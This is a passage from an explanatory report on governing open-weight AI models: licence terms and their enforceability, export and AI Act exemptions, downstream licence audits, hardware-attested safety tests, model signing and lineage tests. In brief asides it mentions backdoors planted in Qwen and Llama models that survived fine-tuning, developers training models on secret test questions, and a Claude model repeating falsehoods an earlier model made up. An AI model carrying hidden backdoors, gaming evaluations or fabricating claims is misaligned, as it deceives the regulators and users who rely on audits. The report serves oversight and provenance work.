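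Other licences restrict how a model may be used. The best-known family is OpenRAIL (Open Responsible AI Licenses). These licences let anyone use, change and share the model for free, even commercially, for any purpose not on a forbidden list, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same list. The version for the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to give medical advice. If the Beijing developer had chosen those terms, the clinics in Lisbon would break them whenever their app answered a patient's question about a symptom, even if the app met every European rule.

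About 40,000 software and model repositories used licences with behavioural-use clauses by the end of 2023, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). For *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had an open-source licence. The team also runs a website that builds licences with use restrictions from 10 compulsory and 15 optional clauses. Its users often chose clauses against disinformation and seldom chose ones about warfare or bodily harm, so the resulting licences may not cover the dangers that governments worry about most.

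Large companies often write their own terms. Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, comes with a use policy and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model, from December 2024, sets the limit at 100 million.

Both licences also exclude some territories. Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the EU or companies based there, but people in the EU may use products that others build on them. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and it forbids using or sharing the model there. A clinic in Lisbon could therefore buy an American company's app that runs on Llama 4 but could not run the model itself, and it could not use HunyuanVideo in either way.

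A clause that clearly excludes the EU might keep a model outside the AI Act's rules for providers. Meta's clause can hardly do this, since it expressly allows some use in the EU. Tencent's comes closer to a clear exclusion, but it does not stop anyone in Portugal from downloading the files from a public page. If the European Commission accepts Tencent's clause, the company avoids the duties of a provider. If not, Tencent cannot claim the open-source exemption either, because its licence excludes whole countries.

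Terms also change between versions. Stable Diffusion moved from a use-restricted licence to an open-source one and back. DeepSeek restricted use of its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence. Llama 2's licence forbade using the model's output to improve other language models, and Llama 3.1's replaced that ban with a rule about naming derived models. Anyone who builds on a model needs the licence for that version.

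### Copyright, contract and a file of numbers

A licence can draw its force from contract or from copyright. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but copyright works against everyone, so whoever copies a protected work without permission infringes the copyright, even if they never saw the terms. The licence is the permission, and people who break its conditions can lose it. An American appeals court applied this reasoning to open-source software in 2008. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a court in Milan held in 2023 that a company had lost its rights by breaking the terms of a permissive BSD licence.

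Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably have no copyright in model weights under US law. Copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of values. US law also excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright, and weights are close to a procedure for turning an input into an output.

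The best argument for copyright in model weights is that American courts protect object code, which is also a string of numbers that hardly anyone can read. Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, answer that a compiler produces object code from a program somebody wrote, while weights have no such source text. A developer could instead claim copyright in the training data, but most of that belongs to other people, or in the software that runs the model, but users can easily replace that. *Shadow Derivatives*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, treats the lack of protection for functional things as a deliberate policy that preserves competition, which gives judges a reason not to extend copyright to weights.

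Legal protection for model weights may differ outside the United States. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars with similar doubts about Canadian and EU law, but the EU also has a separate right, which the United States lacks, for people who invest heavily in making a database. It probably does not cover weights, because the items in a database must be independent and individually accessible, and a single weight means nothing alone. The UK's 1988 copyright act protects some works that a computer generates without a human author, which might suit weights better. A provider cannot choose the most favourable of these laws for everyone, because whether a copyright exists generally depends on the law of the country where the copying takes place. A licence can still name the law that governs it as a contract, as Meta's names California's and Tencent's names Hong Kong's.

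That leaves contract, and the first difficulty is showing that anyone agreed to the terms. American courts usually enforce online terms if the site displayed them prominently, and are more sceptical of terms behind a link that is easy to miss. Meta's official download page makes people click to accept. But people upload copies elsewhere, and those who download such a copy may never see any terms, in which case they have no contract with Meta.

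Even a valid contract may fail in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. The appeals courts disagree about when this happens:

- In 1996 the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, enforced a licence in a software box. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, so it differs from copyright.
- In 2022 the Second Circuit, in New York, rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics and was trying to control copying by contract.
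- In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against X on similar grounds, after a company had collected and sold public posts from the platform.

A developer without copyright in its weights seems to be in a similar position to Genius, which didn't own the copyright in the lyrics on its site and lost its contract claim against Google because federal copyright law overrode it. Whether a licence term would be overridden in the same way depends on what it restricts. Henderson and Lemley think bans on training competing models are the most vulnerable, since they restrict copying and competition directly. A ban on impersonating real people has a better chance because it concerns harmful conduct. The override comes from American law, so a clause that fails in New York might still be enforceable in Lisbon.

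### Replies to the case against enforcement

By late 2024 no developer had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use clause, as far as Henderson and Lemley knew, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make fake nude images. Meta sent takedown notices after its first LLaMA model leaked, but gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that made fake nude images, but did so under public law. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses by statute, and that policymakers should not rely on licences to prevent them.

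Chae and colleagues reply that a licence can work without a lawsuit. A site can require people to acknowledge the rules before a download, users can report abuse, developers can earn or lose a reputation, and a platform can remove offending models. These measures are plausible, but a platform could adopt all of them under its own rules, so they are better evidence that hosts are useful than that licence clauses are.

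McDuff and colleagues see detection as the main problem. They accept that nobody has tested the clauses in court and that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking", and they want better ways of identifying models and their output. Such tools would help a developer show that a company used its model, but would help less in showing what the company used it for or in binding somebody who never accepted the terms.

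A licence can influence a careful company even if it might not be enforceable. A hospital's lawyers would probably not approve a product that relies on the theory that weights have no copyright, particularly if the hospital operates in several countries. They would choose a model with clearer terms. But such organisations were unlikely to misuse the model anyway, and the licence has little effect on anonymous users.

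### One clause and two exemptions

Use restrictions have drawbacks even when nobody enforces them. Suppose the Beijing developer adds this clause to its licence: "You may not use this model for military purposes or give it to anyone who will."

The EU exemption allows only narrow, objective bans on dangerous uses. A ban on all military purposes is probably too broad, because it would cover the payroll of an army hospital. The exemption also limits the terms a licence can set on sharing. The developer may require the same terms for every copy or, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, let people put their modified versions under closed licences. A developer that decides who may receive the model would probably lose the exemption.

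The US exclusion for published material depends on the narrower question of whether people may pass the material on without restriction. Its wording does not mention use, so a licence that bans only military use should still qualify. A ban on giving the model to certain people restricts sharing directly, so the weights may not count as published.

If the files lose the exclusion, the export regulations apply to them again, but the provider does not necessarily need a permit. The US government never enforced its 2025 control on weights, so most transfers would probably still not require one. A transfer to Huawei would, and Huawei can use a public download page like anyone else. A clause meant to keep the model away from armies could therefore make an ordinary upload legally riskier than one with no conditions.

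So a limit on sharing can cost a release both exemptions, while a limit on use mainly threatens the European one. The same test gives these results for the common licences:

| Licence | EU open-source exemption | US published exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Kept | Kept |
| OpenRAIL, with a long list of banned uses | Doubtful | Probably kept, since people may share with anyone on the same terms |
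| Company licence with a user cap | Lost | Probably kept if anyone may share the model |
| Licence that excludes territories | Lost, unless the exclusion takes the model out of the Act's provider rules altogether | Doubtful if it forbids sharing in those territories |
| Research only, no sharing | Lost | Lost |

A similar question may arise in China, where draft export rules give open-source releases an automatic permit. A developer with a restrictive licence would want to ask the commerce ministry whether its release still qualifies.

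Under European rules, a provider can lose the open-source exemption by restricting use in its licence only if the model is below the threshold for systemic risk, because models above it are not exempt. The trade-off between restricting use and keeping the exemption is therefore sharpest for smaller models, which are usually less dangerous.

A provider that still wants a use restriction could write: "You may not use this model to develop biological or chemical weapons. Give these terms to anyone you share it with." The ban is narrow and objective, and anyone may still receive the model, so the provider would probably keep both exemptions. But the clause adds little, because such weapons are already illegal in most countries.

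Some developers release models under Apache 2.0 and publish a separate list of banned uses. Alibaba does this with its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied, but the models' own pages do not mention the list. Such a list is best read as advice. Chae and colleagues think Apache 2.0 leaves no room for extra limits and often overrides them, because it grants broad rights and sets out all its conditions for sharing.

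### Three audits of what happens downstream

A licence term can guide people only if they see it, whether or not a court would enforce it. A research group at Queen's University in Canada has checked how often developers keep licence terms when they turn models into applications.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, for Python programs that load any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", and found 136,375 software projects. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the projects that used it. The licences conflicted in 128,568 (35.5%) of the 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 84.9% of those conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, and the project had only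 a permissive one.

The result depends heavily on the rules used to identify a conflict. When the team applied the European Commission's compatibility rules for ordinary software licences to the same links, the share fell from 35.5% to 3.2%, because those rules do not cover the special terms of AI licences. The team's own rules require a project to include the model's original terms. That requirement suits a project that distributes the model's weights. But a program can also download the model by name when it runs, and then an MIT licence on the program's code does not apply to the model. The 35.5% is a fair measure of how often projects leave out the model's terms, but it probably overstates how often anyone breaks them.

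The second audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, of which 87,639 had a recognisable licence at all three stages. In those chains, when a model had a machine-learning licence, the application built on it also had one only 4.2% of the time. For example, 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on the code-writing model StarCoder had dropped its terms.

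The 35.5% and 4.2% figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. The 2025 figure is a failure rate among all links, including the many that start from a permissive model and rarely conflict with anything. The 2026 figure is a survival rate that covers only models with machine-learning licences. The comparable survival rate in the 2025 audit is 0.4%, so both audits found that machine-learning licence terms nearly always disappear.

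The rise from 0.4% to 4.2% is poor evidence that developers became more careful. The 2026 audit could include only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. It also left out applications with no recognisable licence, and counted each use of a model in an application once for every dataset the model was trained on.

Indifference to licences does not fully explain why AI terms get lost. Copyleft licences, which require people to share derived works on the same terms, survived 39.0% of the steps from model to application in the 2026 audit. Jewitt and colleagues point out that software companies have had tools for checking copyleft for decades, but have nothing comparable for checking a ban on surveillance. Better tools might preserve more of the AI terms, though they could not make anyone follow the terms.

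Models released under permissive licences often lack the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all carried an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label. Of the 4,077 models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept its notice.

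Jewitt and colleagues warn that, without the licence text, users may have no valid permission and could face infringement claims. If Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have no copyright in the United States, that risk is smaller there, because users don't need a copyright licence for them. The missing text still matters where the law is less clear, and it also leaves the provider without the liability disclaimer the licence contains. To fix this, the provider only has to put the licence file beside the weights.

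### What a licence can do in a compliance regime

A licence is an easy way to give notice. It can name the version, point to the safety tests and list the few uses that are illegal almost everywhere. Standard wording would help, as McDuff and colleagues argued in 2024, because people could learn the terms once and a ruling on one licence would help them interpret the others. Copies have to keep the notice, though, and the audits suggest that most will lose it unless tools include it automatically.

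A licence can also divide liability between the people who accept it. MIT and Apache 2.0 offer the work without a warranty, which makes it harder for the clinics to sue the Beijing developer over a faulty answer. The disclaimer does not bind a regulator, or a patient who never accepted the licence, and no clause can release a provider from a duty under the AI Act.

A licence can bind firms that the provider can identify, but a signed contract does this much better than a text file. Collecting names on the download page is a poor substitute for a contract, because the names could count as payment and the provider could then lose the EU exemption for open-source AI.

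Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models. Their version would refer to models and outputs instead of source code, cover rights other than copyright, say whether people may train other models on the outputs, and include a use policy. The first three changes would remove real doubts and need not restrict anyone. The use policy would bring back the problem with the EU exemption unless it was very short.

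For most models below the systemic-risk threshold, a provider does better to publish under an unchanged permissive licence and keep stricter terms for separate contracts with companies that want extras such as support, a hosted service or an unreleased version. The Beijing developer could sell support to the chain of clinics on condition that the clinics report serious faults, install corrected versions and agree to settle disputes in a named court. If the clinics broke those promises, the developer could end the support and sue for damages. It would have no such claim against a clinic that had only downloaded the model.

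## Attesting to what was tested and documented

A licence can point to a model's safety tests, but it gives no reason to believe the results. A signed attestation is meant to provide one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) compares attestations to ways of showing who someone is. Saying a name aloud is a weak claim, showing a photo ID is a stronger one, and showing an ID that can be looked up in a database is stronger still. Similarly, a model's attestation is more credible if a stranger can check it. For an open-weight model, that stranger may be a foreign official who has the weights but no authority over the people who trained them.

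### Who signs, and who could lie

The provider, an outside assessor or a secure chip can sign an attestation.

Only the provider, here the Beijing developer, knows how much compute it used, what data it trained on and which tests it ran. It also has the best opportunity to mislead regulators, for example by leaving out a bad result. A regulator in Lisbon can rerun the tests on the published weights, but it has to rely on the threat of a penalty to get honest answers about compute and data. The EU can fine a provider for misleading answers to a formal request, and California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but these rules do little to deter a company that does no business in either place.

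An outside assessor signs a statement that it ran named tests on a named file. The provider usually pays the assessor, so the provider can look for a lenient one. The provider could also send the assessor a tamer version than the one it plans to publish. With an open-weight model, this substitution is easy to catch if the assessor's report includes the file's hash.

It is harder for a foreign regulator to know whether the assessor is competent. EU product law handles this by having governments approve testing bodies. The European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records that participants asked whether these bodies could accept test reports from laboratories outside the EU, but it records no answer.

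A secure chip signs a statement that a particular program ran on a particular file and produced a particular result. The regulator checks the signature with a public key from the chip's maker. Anyone relying on the result has to trust the chip and its maker, but not the person who ran the test.

### What the EU requires of open-source stewards

The EU has already had to decide how much paperwork to ask of people who give software away. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for hardware and software products. The Linux Foundation notes that the act mainly targets manufacturers, who must check every component they build in, including free ones written by others. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start in December 2027.

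The Act has a separate, lighter category for open-source software stewards, organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Under Article 24, a steward has to:

- write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws, and document it so that others can verify it,
- give that documentation to a market surveillance authority that makes a reasoned request, in a language the authority can easily understand,
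- report actively exploited flaws, to the extent that it is involved in development, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides to developers.

Under the Act, an authority can order a steward to correct a failure, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*, but stewards are exempt from fines. A steward is therefore responsible for having a sensible process, while the manufacturer is responsible for the product. The same division of responsibility could suit a non-profit that coordinates volunteers building an open model.

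But most open-source software has no steward. FOSDEM's *Can security attestations deliver on their promise to simplify due diligence*, the summary of a conference talk, points to hundreds of thousands of widely used JavaScript and Rust packages without one. Article 25 offers another way to give manufacturers evidence about these packages. It lets the European Commission create voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the Act's requirements. The talk calls this an open-source counterpart to the CE mark, which manufacturers put on a product to declare that it meets EU rules.

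The Commission does not seem to have created an attestation programme yet. In June 2026 it told its expert group that attestation was a "priority strand" of its open-source work and that it expected a contractor's final report shortly. In November, OpenSSF (2026) reported that manufacturers at a workshop in Prague still wanted to know how to assess open-source components and what to do when an assessment raised concerns. The Commission is also writing guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act, and tentatively planned to adopt that guidance by the end of 2026.

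### The dispute over voluntary attestations

The Open Regulatory Compliance group, which works through the Eclipse Foundation, made its case for Article 25 in April. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, argues that many manufacturers send the same questions to the same maintainers, and compares this to a denial-of-service attack. One standard attestation could answer all of them. Manufacturers could also pay for the security work behind it, which would give projects a steadier income. The group wants several levels of attestation, including a free basic one, and says that a project's choice not to offer a higher level should not count as a sign of non-compliance.

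In *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, Madalin Neag, OpenSSF's EU policy adviser, doubts that such a scheme would stay voluntary in practice. Neag's main worry is that a signed statement would end up in contracts and audits and look like a guarantee, even though open-source licences disclaim all warranties and maintainers do not control how others use their code. Neag also expects that paid attestations would favour well-funded projects, whatever the quality of their code, and that a statement about fast-changing software would usually be out of date by the time a manufacturer used it. The US government's attestation form for software suppliers is a cautionary example. It was designed for sellers of proprietary software, and open-source communities almost universally rejected it when companies suggested it for their projects.

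Neag would rather have manufacturers collect evidence that development tools produce automatically, such as lists of components and records of known flaws. OpenSSF's *Global Cyber Policy* page and a later article by Neag call this transparency rather than assurance, because a project publishes facts without promising anything. Both sides want standard, reusable evidence and leave the manufacturer liable, but they differ mainly over whether a volunteer should sign a statement and whether anyone should pay for it. In the Linux Foundation's *The CRA Readiness Reality* (2026), 61% of non-commercial contributors were unsure whether the Act applied to them, although it excludes non-commercial development.

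Neag's objections are weaker for large AI models. Published weights are a fixed file, so a test result still describes that file even if testers later find better ways to bring out its abilities. Companies publish the strongest models and have the resources to sign statements about them. The objections apply much more strongly to a student who uploads a fine-tuned model for fun. A regime could therefore require attestations from the providers and modifiers who would have to give notice of a release, and keep them voluntary for everyone else.

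### How a secure chip attests to a test

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to run a test when the provider and the auditor do not trust each other. The provider does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want the provider to see the test questions. Both use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read or change what happens inside. The audit works like this:

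1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. A computer starts the sealed environment from software that anyone can inspect. The hardware measures this software, meaning that it calculates hashes of what it has loaded.
3. The environment creates an encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement containing the key and the measurements.
4. The provider and the auditor each check this statement. If they recognise the software, they encrypt the model and the test and send them in.
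5. The environment decrypts both, calculates their hashes and runs the test in a further isolated area, so that neither the model's code nor the test's code can tamper with the result.
6. The hardware signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to a single overall result.
7. The environment publishes this statement in a public log.

A regulator in another country then checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key, the measurements against the published software, and the model's hash against the files on the download page, without needing to see the questions.

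For an open-weight model, keeping the test questions secret matters more than keeping the weights secret, since the provider is about to publish the weights. Biological test questions can be dangerous in themselves, and a developer who has the questions can train the model to do well on them. If a test is public, rerunning it on the downloaded model is cheaper than relying on special hardware.

### What the prototypes achieved

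Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards. They compressed it to fit into the sealed environment, which ran on ordinary processors, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They compared the results with those of the same compressed model outside the environment and of the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

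| | Sealed environment | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The sealed environment barely changed the scores, but the uncompressed model did noticeably better on general knowledge than the compressed one, so an audit of the compressed model may understate what the uncompressed model can do. The hardware can attest that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but not that the two are equally capable.

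The audit cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU and leaves out the sealed environment. The audit took about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, which the GPU could process in about eight minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with similar protection to bring the extra cost down to as little as five times.

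Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a version that uses such a GPU, Nvidia's H100, with a protected Intel processor. Signing and measuring made a general-knowledge test on three small models take 0.9% to 11.2% longer, depending mostly on whether the test data fitted into protected memory. These figures exclude any slowdown from the protected mode itself, because the baseline machine was already using it.

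PAL*M can also attest that someone made a model by fine-tuning a particular original on a particular dataset. This attestation added at most 2.3% to the time. Training data is often too large for protected memory, so the system has to read it from an ordinary disk, where somebody could change it. PAL*M hashes each record together with its position in the dataset as the program reads it, and combines the hashes into one fingerprint that does not depend on the order of reading. Swapping or altering any record changes the fingerprint. The team also checked the protocol with software that searches for logical flaws.

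Neither prototype comes close to the scale of a leading model. PAL*M's method assumes that the weights fit in one GPU's memory, which was 94 gigabytes in the prototype. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about 30 such GPUs. The largest model the team trained from scratch had 124 million weights, and they left attestation of training across many machines for later work. Hardware therefore can't yet confirm that a provider stayed under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

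The signatures also depend on Amazon, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies. A Chinese ministry might not accept their word about a model, just as an American agency might not accept a Chinese chip maker's. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each authority can rely on a maker it trusts. But breaking any one of the systems would expose the test questions.

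Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that current AI chips might not withstand attacks by a determined government. PAL*M's security analysis leaves out physical attacks on the hardware. This is a serious gap if a provider runs the audit in its own building, so it would be better to run the audit in a data centre that neither the provider nor its government controls.

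### What a true attestation leaves open

The Beijing developer's attestation stops applying once the start-up in São Paulo has fine-tuned the model. The new model might behave much the same, or it might have lost its safeguards. A PAL*M-style attestation could show that the new version came from the Beijing file, but somebody would still have to test it.

A genuine result can also come from an irrelevant test. None of the three tests in the Cambridge prototype measured whether a model can break into a network or help make a weapon. Schnabl and colleagues say their method works well for small, hand-made datasets. AISI's simulated network attacks would be much harder to fit into a sealed environment. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so evaluators may remain unable to measure some important properties even if the hardware works perfectly. An attestation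 should therefore include the exact test, its version and the score. If it only states that the model passed, the reader cannot judge whether the test was any good.

### A one-page form for three jurisdictions

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that a provider can fill in to meet its documentation duty. The form covers the model's identity, size, licence, uses, training data, compute and energy use, and shows which details are meant for the AI Office, national authorities or firms that build on the model. It does not cover safety test results, which the code puts in a separate report for models with systemic risk.

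A shorter form could take the lines that several authorities need and add the tests. The full documentation would stay with the provider.

| Line on the form | Use in the EU | Use in US states | Use in China | How an authority abroad can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's legal name, contact and signatory | Gives the AI Office an address even if the provider has no representative | Contact for California's report on a new model | Identifies the exporter | Company register |
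| Model name, release date, file hash, parent model | Identifies the model | Release date for the same report | Identifies the technology | Calculate the hash of the downloaded files |
| Number of weights, training compute and margin of error | Thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Draft thresholds of 2 trillion weights or 10^26 FLOP | Count the weights, but rely on the provider for compute |
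| Licence, inputs and outputs, intended uses | Open-source exemption | Required in California's report | Automatic permit for open-source releases | Read the licence and try the model |
| Link to the summary of training content, and whether the data included China's "core" or "important" data | Training summary | None | Draft export ban or permit | Mostly the provider's word |
| Each test's name, version and score, whether safeguards were on, and who ran it | Risk assessment for the largest models | Summary of risk assessments by large developers | Some use in judging hacking ability | Repeat public tests and check the signature on secret ones |

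The Beijing developer could fill this in once and put it next to the weights. It would not replace the separate filings, such as China's export registration or the security assessment for public chatbots, which looks largely for content that Chinese law forbids. A foreign authority could also ignore the test results unless its government had agreed to mutual recognition. But three authorities reading the same page would at least notice if the developer had given them different figures for training compute.

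A one-page form also has a legal advantage. If China barred the developer from sending detailed test records abroad, it might still allow a page of scores, and a European authority could repeat the public tests itself.

The provider should sign the whole form, and an assessor or a chip should sign only the lines it can support. Each line would show who or what attests to it, so an official would not mistake the developer's own estimate of its compute for a laboratory's measurement. The start-up in São Paulo would fill in a new form for its medical version, listing the Beijing file's hash as the parent and replacing the developer's test results with its own.

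## Proving where a model came from

The form has a line for the parent of the São Paulo start-up's model, but a start-up that wanted to pass off the Beijing model as its own would leave that line blank. An honest publisher can make its records hard to forge. Where records are missing or false, a lineage test can compare two models to estimate whether one was derived from the other.

### How many models name a parent

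Hugging Face gives uploaders an optional field for the model's parent and does not check what they enter. Fewer than 30% of its models name a parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025). *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing models, says that over 60% document no parentage, but that figure comes from the *Atlas* paper, where it refers to models with no documentation at all. It looks too high even for that, since *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a description page, or model card, for 67% of models.

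Some of these models have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch, and others name the parent in the text of the card but leave the field for it blank. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched only the card text in 2,055 cases where the parent was known, and found the right parent in 54.3% of them. Those uploaders may have been more careful than most, but carelessness rather than concealment probably explains many of the blank fields.

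An unrecorded parent model matters most when someone finds a fault in it. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have planted backdoors in Qwen and Llama models that survived fine-tuning. If the Beijing model had such a backdoor, the clinics in Lisbon would need to know that their app descends from that model.

### Signing a model

A developer can sign a release so that anyone can check who published it and whether the files have changed. The usual format is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works with several kinds of signing key. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the steps are:

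1. A program calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the weights and the settings.
2. It puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key. The certificate soon expires.
4. The program signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file beside the weights.
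5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that is designed to expose tampering.
6. Anyone who downloads the model calculates the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry.

One signature covers the whole list because separate signatures would let someone combine the weights of one version with the settings of another. Short-lived certificates leave no long-term key to steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* points out that the log also lets a company notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

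A Chinese developer may not want to depend on a service backed by American companies. It can use its own certificate instead, but a foreign authority then needs another way to learn whose certificate it is. The notice before release could include the certificate.

Few hubs have adopted signing. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's Kaggle has tried automatically signing each upload with the uploader's account identity, as OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Hugging Face does not seem to sign uploads automatically, and Sigstore's announcement mentions it only as a site that could add the signing tool.

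A valid signature identifies the signer, who may not have made the model. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, but the signature proves only that the copy came from NVIDIA. Under Kaggle's system, someone who copied the Beijing model and uploaded it from a new account would also get a valid signature.

Like an attestation, a signature stops applying once someone fine-tunes the model or compresses it to run on a smaller machine. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends chaining signatures. The start-up would check the Beijing signature, then sign its own manifest with a reference to the parent model. The clinics could follow the chain back to Beijing, but only if the start-up chose to create it. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting a signer who makes false claims, which deters a company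 like IBM but not someone who can open another account.

### What a bill of materials adds

Bills of materials list what went into a product. Software companies already use them to find products that contain a faulty component, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI that can record a model's parent models, datasets and licences. If the developer signs the bill together with the weights, nobody can later replace the list unnoticed, though it may have been wrong from the start.

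Bills of materials usually cover only direct dependencies, but a model's ancestry goes much further back. Hong and colleagues traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some nine steps away from the finished model. For one family, OLMo 3, they mapped 681 items, such as models, datasets and websites, and 1,357 links between them.

Hong and colleagues distinguish 13 kinds of dependency between models. Fine-tuning is the obvious one, but a developer can also use another model to write training data, to label or filter it, or to judge the results. A model that only filtered the data passes on none of its weights, but its biases can affect what the new model learns. They also found that an early version of Claude 4 had repeated false statements made up by Claude 3, because its training data included some of the older model's output.

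A small company could not produce a map of that size for every release. Hong and colleagues suggest tracing back only as far as the next major model, which should have its own map. The start-up would then list the Beijing model, its Portuguese medical texts and any other model used to write or filter them, and the Beijing developer would be responsible for everything earlier.

### Testing two models for shared ancestry

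Signatures and bills of materials help when a model's maker wants to be honest. For other cases, researchers have built tests that don't need the maker's cooperation.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only models' outputs to check whether one was derived from another. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model still tends to continue a text as its parent would. The tester gives the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models the same random beginnings of text, leaving out any with an obvious continuation. The tester then counts how often the suspect picks the same next token as each of the others. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control model, the test reports a match.

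Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare the weights instead. Language models contain blocks that multiply their input by a matrix A, apply a simple function, multiply by a second matrix B, and add the result back to the input. The test multiplies the two matrices, M = BA. In all trained models, M has a similar pattern along its diagonal, which would make strangers look related, so the test removes it:

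R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder is specific to one training run and the models derived from it. The lineage score is the average similarity between the two models' R matrices. It is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

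The score also stays the same under a common way of hiding a model's origin, which is to shuffle a block's internal units without changing what the model does. The shuffle P replaces A with PA and B with BPᵀ, where Pᵀ undoes P, so the product BPᵀPA still equals BA. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled four public models, an ordinary comparison of the weights lost more than 93% of its signal.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, combines four kinds of evidence from the weights. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that may take up 15 gigabytes, compares this sample with a database of 37 base models, and takes about two minutes. It can decline to give a verdict, because its makers consider a false accusation the worst error it could make. It can also estimate the proportions used in a merged model, which is made by averaging the weights of several others. For one merge with published proportions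 of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, each estimate was within 0.011.

In the results below, precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models that the test finds.

| Test | Models covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues, answers only | Over 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Thakur and Khoury, full weights | 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs of language models with 30 million weights | Perfect separation, including after disguise |
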